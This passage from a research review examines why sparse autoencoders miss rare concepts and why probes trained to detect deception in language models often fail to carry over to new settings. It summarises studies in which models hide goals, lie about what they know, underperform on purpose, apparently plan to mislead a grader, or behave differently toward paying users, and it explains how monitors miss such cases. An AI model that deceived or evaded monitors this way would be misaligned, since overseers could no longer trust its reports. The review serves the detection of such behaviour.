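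(1/t) log((1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ))

Here Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i, N is the number of examples in a batch, and t controls how much weight the worst examples get. The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero, and the largest single loss as t becomes very large. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. In the ordinary average, each gets a quarter of the weight, but with t = 1 the fourth gets 95%.

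The tilted loss can help an SAE learn a rare concept that it reconstructs badly, but it puts more weight on any example with a large error, including garbled text. Muhamed and colleagues also say that the tilted loss covers more concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

They tested specialised SAEs on a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies. Its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it could tell the professions apart by gender. They used SAE latents to find and remove gender information, and report that specialised SAEs raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5%. Five biographies were enough to retrieve the data for this specialisation. The result shows that specialisation can be useful, but gender is not a rare concept, and the classifier was built on a model with only 70 million parameters.

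The method requires researchers to know which subject they are looking for, so it would suit a search for concepts about nerve agents better than a search for dangers nobody has thought of. Finding unforeseen dangers is one of the main reasons to use an unsupervised tool.

### Controlling how often latents fire

Researchers can also change how the SAE learns instead of changing the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias during training. Lowering the bias makes a latent fire on fewer tokens, and raising it can revive one that has stopped firing. These adjustments replace the usual sparsity penalty, so λ no longer determines which features are too weak to get a latent.

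They proved that a simplified version of this method recovers every feature if the activations come from their statistical model. In that model, each activation vector is a sum of a few features with positive strengths, and there can be more features than dimensions. They also tested a practical version on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent latents across training runs than standard methods.

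The proof shows that an SAE can recover overlapping features if the model's conditions hold. But it doesn't guarantee that an SAE of practical size will find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The SAE still needs enough latents and examples, and a latent that has to fire once in a thousand tokens can't be reserved for a concept that occurs once in a million.

### High scores with random directions

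An SAE can score well on standard tests while recovering few of the right directions, so its scores may not reveal missing concepts. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for every direction.

When features were equally common, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only three of the 3,200 directions had a closely matching latent. When frequencies were very uneven, the same designs explained 71% of the variance and matched 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The best design in the uneven test matched 43%. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions when frequencies were equal, so the low scores partly reflect the choice of design. The artificial features also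 lacked the correlations found in language.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but left part of each SAE at its random starting values, or close to them. They compared these with fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a latent fires from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
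| Changing a chosen attribute by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results in the table show that a high score on some common tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, including rare ones. They don't show that training is useless, because the partly random SAEs still had some trained components. Full training also helped more when a test combined five latents. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, which measured whether editing a few latents changed how the model handled a grammatical task, an SAE with random output directions did much worse than trained ones.

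Latents for rare patterns may also be less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear if they retrained the SAE from a different random start. The latents that were unlikely to reappear mostly responded to infrequent surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually. But as a group they covered much the same space in each run, so different SAEs may divide the same information among their latents in different ways. A researcher who finds a latent for a rare concept in one SAE should check whether it appears in another.

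### Dark matter

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and researchers call this missing part dark matter. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet each left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. Rare concepts without latents probably account for only part of this remainder.

Engels and colleagues measured how the unexplained share changes with the number of latents, n, in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They fitted the formula

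0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

which gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. With unlimited latents, 18.6% would still be unexplained. If the remainder were only rare concepts of the kind in Michaud and colleagues' simplest model, it would shrink towards zero as the SAE grew. The 18.6% is an extrapolation, though, so it could turn out to be lower in much larger SAEs.

Several other things can contribute to the remaining reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty makes latents activate slightly too weakly even when their directions are right, and a few straight directions reconstruct a curved feature poorly. Some of the activations may also be too dense for any sparse combination of latents to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs tended to have their biggest errors in the same contexts as small ones, which suggests that adding latents doesn't solve the hardest cases.

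An SAE that reconstructs 93% of a vector's variance could still miss most of what determines the model's answer. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that used the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds directions according to how strongly they affect the words a model is ready to produce. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of these directions, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the small part for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

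### Tools that translate activations into text

Partly because of such difficulties, leading laboratories now rely less on decomposing a whole network into understandable parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), and the team there now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey considers translating activations into text a promising alternative. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

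The best-developed example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. One language model turns an activation vector into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The loss is

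‖h − ĥ‖²

averaged over activations from text similar to a model's training data, where h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction. The NLAs they evaluated explained 60–80% of the variance.

This loss favours frequent concepts, as an SAE's does. If mentioning a concept with frequency p reduces the squared error by s² whenever the concept is present, learning to mention it lowers the average loss by ps². A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may never come up during training, so the NLA would get no direct training in recognising it.

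Unlike an SAE, an NLA doesn't have a fixed number of latents to divide among concepts. Both of its models start as copies of the model under study, so it already has words for any concept that model can name, and it can combine them in new ways. Rare concepts compete mainly for space in a short description. I therefore expect a weaker frequency bias than in an SAE, though I'm inferring this from the design, not from measurements.

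The evidence so far is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the original text and found that claims about its general theme were more accurate than claims about details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. A bias towards common concepts could produce such errors, since themes are usually more common than particular names. But the errors could also occur because the activations carry little information about exact names, however common those names are.

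On the other hand, NLAs have described thoughts that are presumably uncommon in the text used to train them. One suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to mislead a grader during a task, although the model wrote nothing about this. Others suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Researchers can't check these descriptions directly, but the signs of suspicion became less frequent when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were right.

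Other translation tools can have different biases. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about activations, using a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers. The subjects the model can recognise may therefore depend on the dataset's coverage, and researchers could deliberately include rare ones.

The original Jacobian lens gives equal weight to every token position when it averages over text, so common contexts dominate the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that groups similar activations and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, it mostly discards groups that give poor results. This makes the lens more reliable overall, but could make it worse for a rare concept if the discarded groups include the contexts where that concept occurs.

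A direct test would be to plot how often each tool correctly identifies a concept against the concept's frequency, as Templeton and colleagues did for SAE latents. To separate the tool's bias from the network's, researchers would have to vary how often the concept appears in the tool's training data while leaving the network unchanged.

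## What frequency does and does not explain about detecting deception

A model may deceive people without showing it in its text, so researchers have trained probes to detect deception from activations. These probes often work well on one test and badly on another. If deception is rare in training data, models may represent it poorly, which would explain the failures. But it isn't obvious that deception is rare, and the probes may be failing for other reasons.

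### Is deception rare in training data?

Lying is a common subject in training text, and a model must represent lies to predict such text well. When a murderer in a detective story claims to have spent the evening at home, predicting what happens next depends on representing that claim as a lie. Because the concept of lying is frequent and useful, efficient coding predicts that a model will represent it accurately.

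A model deceives when it asserts something that it represents as false. Pretraining text seldom shows a model doing this, since people tell nearly all the lies in it. Later training suppresses deception when it rewards honest answers, but may encourage it when it rewards answers that merely look good to a grader.

Researchers have historically found it hard to make a model's default assistant character deceive at all, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Because models rarely deceive spontaneously, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used games, instructions and pressure to collect lies for *Telling FIBS*.

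Frequency doesn't clearly predict how well a model represents its own deception. If the model uses the same features for its own lies as for a fictional character's, human lies in the training data have already trained those features, and the rarity of its own lies hardly matters. If it uses different features for its own lies, it has had few examples to learn them from. A feature's frequency depends on which cases the model represents with it, and word counts in the training data don't show which cases those are.

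### How rare falsehoods can be

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested how the frequency of false statements affects what small transformers represent. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in true sequences and random in false ones. A model that detects a wrong first attribute should therefore stop predicting the correct second one.

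If there are very many possible attributes, noticing this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits, where f is the share of false sequences. The last column below divides this benefit by f:

| Share of false sequences | Average benefit (bits) | Benefit per false sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 11.4 |

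As falsehoods get rarer, detecting each one matters more, because a model trained on fewer of them is more confident and so incurs a higher loss when one appears. But this only slightly offsets their rarity. When their frequency drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average benefit of detecting them still falls about sevenfold.

In this simple setting, models trained on data with 1% false sequences memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 steps, when the model had seen roughly 10,000 false sequences. Rarer false sequences delayed the separation further, but it still appeared when they made up 0.1% of the data. It didn't appear when every sequence was true.

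Ravfogel and colleagues also studied Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. A linear probe separated true from false statements about which language people speak with more than 95% accuracy. Putting false rather than true statements before a sentence made the model's probability for the correct answer about 4.6 times lower, and pushing the activations towards the "true" side tended to raise it. So the model represents falsehood in simple text and uses that representation in its predictions, as expected for something common and useful.

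The frequency of falsehood in real text is harder to measure. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of the events they were certain about as not having happened. But a report that a strike did not take place can be true, so this figure is a poor measure of how often people lie. The experiment with small transformers also does not show what happens when a model's own deception is rare.

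### The first deception probes

Most studies score probes by their AUC (short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest responses as more deceptive. For example, if two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the probe correctly ranks three of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, so its AUC is 0.75.

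Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a language model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input covered "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that would make the statement true or false.

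This simple probe transferred surprisingly well to realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives its AUC as 0.96 to 0.999. The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can be high even when a detector misses about a quarter of deceptive responses.

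### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. Its average AUC was only 0.689. The AUC was 0.374 on one set, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned.

They then wrote new pairs of instructions, many of which focused on one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The probe that did best on a validation sample raised the average AUC by 0.032, to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

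The second figure is a best case, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its results. But the gain isn't all luck. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the probe for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

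Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the factual statements 2.5%. All these probes read the same network, so how well it represents deception can't explain why some probes did so much better than others.

The differences suggest that there are several overlapping kinds of deception. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores to the same responses, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Only the counterfeiting probe scored responses differently from all the others.

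Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even worse transfer in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They used four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced themselves. The table compares the AUC of a linear probe trained on other data with that of a probe trained on half of the same dataset, both two-thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
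|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows hazardous information | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is inexact because the second kind of probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, which may have made the lie easier to detect. Still, the activations clearly contained information that the first kind of probe missed.

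An AUC of 0.13 is evidence against weak representation. If the activations carried no relevant information, the probe's scores would be close to random and its AUC close to 0.5. The probe ranks examples in the wrong order so consistently that its scores must track something closely related to the lie, but with the wrong sign.

Moustafa and colleagues looked for a general remedy but found none. The hazardous questions were easier to classify in an earlier layer, and lies about identity in the later one. Training on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations helped on different datasets, and training on a mix of all three was never best.

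In Gemma 2 27B, linear probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had an average AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.50, which is chance, on the ordinary activations. Since probes on the ordinary activations also failed, the main problem can't be that SAEs often lack features for rare concepts.

### "True" or "the answer called for"?

Jayabahu gives one reason why a probe might score far below chance. In his experiment, the system prompt tells a model a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. If the secret bit is 1, the labels are:

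| Who asks | True bit | Answer called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model answers truthfully. The true bit and the answer called for always match in these conversations, as in the first row, where both are 1. The training data therefore can't determine which of the two the probe has learned, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The difference appears only in conversations with a rival, where, if the secret bit is 1, a probe that has learned the truth outputs 1 and one that has learned the answer called for outputs 0.

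With rivals, the true bit and the required answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. If its AUC for the true bit is 0.006, its AUC for the required answer is 0.994. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test. In the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals. Probes trained on both had an AUC of 1.000, so the truth was still easy to read.

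The second group of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come only from separating the labels. Because the prompt stated the secret bit, the probe could also have been reading a copy of it. Jayabahu partly tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached an AUC of 1.000 by layer 24, which makes simple copying less likely.

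Training only on truthful answers doesn't always make a probe fail. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect on held-out conversations with allies had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Jayabahu also doesn't show that aliasing caused the low scores in other studies. But the experiment shows that a probe can fail completely because deception is missing from the probe's training data, however often it appears in the network's training data. Fixing this requires labelled examples of deceptive answers, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

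### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

Wording can confound a probe in a similar way. In the Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous information, 125 of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

To remove this clue, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared lies and honest denials that used the same words, "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions based on the difference between honest and deceptive role-play. These did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen, and were borderline on Gemma. On Mistral, one of them clearly worked.

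They then built a direction for knowledge. They gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, put the same denial after every question, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question. This direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

A detector may not need a feature for deception itself. It could combine what the model knows with what the model asserts, both of which matter constantly in ordinary text. If the model represents both, a lie can be detectable even when the model has rarely lied before.

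### Choosing better training data for probes

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separated what a network represents from what a probe learns. They trained probes on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other deception. They also described the activations by their 100 highest-variance principal components and tried using only some of these. The AUCs for two of the tests were:

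| Probe | Report hiding insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, best few components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test's own kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probe in the third row uses about 15 components on average. Yoo and Skapars chose them using labelled examples from the new setting, so its result is an upper bound. For the second row, a language model chose components from descriptions of the role-play examples that activated them most and least, without access to the new setting. The first three probes were trained on the same examples, so the improvement comes from ignoring parts of the activations that separated honest from deceptive role-play but didn't help elsewhere.

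The low scores in the first row therefore don't mean that the network represented the other deception poorly. Similarly, OLMo-7B had learned facts about stars even though a single linear map couldn't control its answers about them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on much more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's last response contradicts information the model should have from the conversation or from general knowledge. The probe designs ranged from linear probes to small transformers that read many layers and tokens.

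The probes were tested on AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. The strongest had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of such tasks. Performance improved with more training data, up to the largest set of about 153,000 conversations.

This is strong evidence that unrepresentative training data held earlier probes back. It also weakens the argument that each kind of deception needs its own detector, although a flexible probe could learn to recognise several kinds at once. Moustafa and colleagues got no benefit from mixing kinds of lie, but they used only 1,000 examples from the collection that supplied the mixture, which may have been too few. Al Zami and colleagues also made their role-play questions more varied, but this didn't improve their direction's results on Liars' Bench.

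### When the label is wrong

A probe can also appear to fail because the response it missed wasn't deceptive. Smith and colleagues point out that a model may produce a false answer as a learned reflex, without intending to mislead anyone. It may also be role-playing for a user who knows the scene is fictional.

In one test, a user tells a model that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and asks it to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user's goal. A researcher who recorded only the letter would label the response deceptive, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

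A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They suspect it had adopted a false belief about its identity. If so, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good deception detector should not flag it.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training models to lie while checking what they believed. For example, they trained one model to believe that the user was female but deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated a sentence into French on the user's behalf, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer and then denied knowing it.

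They trained 13 such models and tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities. On ordinary models instructed to lie, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

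Wrong labels can't easily explain this drop, since the researchers had checked the models' beliefs. Weak representation no longer seemed a plausible explanation after Hollinsworth and colleagues tested FIBS-trained probes on seven models from the same collection and one of their own. They asked each model about hidden goals it had and hidden goals it didn't have. The written denials could be identical, so a monitor that saw only the text couldn't tell lies from honest answers. The probe had an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models.

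AUC and balanced accuracy are different measures, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the new results suggest that earlier probes missed much of the available information about the lies. The models' output probabilities also contained this information. A simple score based on how likely each model was to output an admission that it had answered untruthfully had a median AUC of 0.913, slightly above the small-transformer probe's 0.908.

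The worst result, an AUC of 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics when questioned in English. The AUC rose to 0.93 after the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation. They suggest that the model hadn't believed it had the hidden goal until the example was there. If so, its earlier denials were honest and had been mislabelled.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that promoted a particular company to paying customers but behaved normally with free users. Their probe detected the model's false denials of this goal to paying customers with an AUC of 0.997. For the same denials to free users, the AUC fell to 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, even a good deception probe could miss the danger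 if it is run while the harmful character is inactive.

### Is rarity still a possible cause?

The evidence best supports unrepresentative probe data as the main cause of poor transfer. Deception also comes in several kinds, which makes the problem worse because a probe trained on one kind can learn clues that don't apply to another. Ambiguous labels explain some failures, especially in role-play and in models trained to lie.

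Rarity may still contribute. But if rarity had left deception poorly represented, even probes trained on the kind of deception they were tested on should have done badly. Most did well, including those of Natarajan and colleagues, which had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Such scores can exaggerate how well a model represents deception, though, because lies and honest answers in the same dataset may also differ in topic or tone.

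Some results are consistent with models representing deception weakly. In Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues' same-dataset probe had an AUC of only 0.61 on false answers to hazardous questions. Mislabelled examples could also explain this, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in the labels for that kind of test. Detection also tends to improve with model capability. Cooney and colleagues found this for instructed lies across 31 models. Every probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents did much worse on the smallest model of each family. Small models might lack the capacity to represent their own deception, or they might understand the situation less well.

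None of these probe studies varied how often a model encountered its own deception during training, and no other study appears to have done so. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the frequency of false statements. Tice and colleagues varied how many stories about AI misbehaviour a model read, but they measured its behaviour, not its representations. Training a model to lie adds many examples of its own deception, but it also changes the model's behaviour and perhaps its beliefs.

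Researchers could test directly whether the frequency of deception in training data affects how well probes detect it. They could train copies of one model on different numbers of conversations in which the assistant knowingly deceives someone, give every copy the same prewritten lies and honest answers, and train a probe on each copy with the same number of labelled examples. The effect might be small. In the experiment with 4chan text, training on data that was up to one-fifth toxic raised the accuracy of toxicity probes by only about one percentage point.

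### One deceptive answer in 100,000

Deception can also be rare among the answers a monitor checks in deployment, in which case most alerts are false even with a good detector.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Out of ten million answers:

| | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 100 | 95 |
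| Honest answers | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alerts are correct, or about 0.1%. In general, if a share q of answers is deceptive, s is the share of these that the detector catches, and a is its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is

sq / (sq + a(1 − q))

Catching every deceptive answer would barely change the result, because there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 105,000.

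Real detectors may do worse than the one in this example. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The highest catch rate that any of the six detectors they evaluated this way reached on any model was 47% of the lies. At that rate, about 0.05% of the alerts in the example would be correct.

A second check on flagged answers can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also caught 95% of lies and raised false alarms on 1% of honest answers, and its errors were independent of the first detector's. About 90 real cases and 1,000 false alarms would remain, so about 8% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But two similar probes are unlikely to make independent errors. For example, both might flag fiction, as Natarajan and colleagues found the standard probe often did.

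Rare deception is also hard to notice by counting alerts. The detector above raises an alert on 1% of answers from a model that never deceives and 5.7% of answers from one that deceives 5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 answers would normally be enough to tell them apart. If the second model deceives only once in 100,000 answers, its alert rate is 1.0009%. Detecting this difference would take hundreds of millions of answers and an extremely precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.
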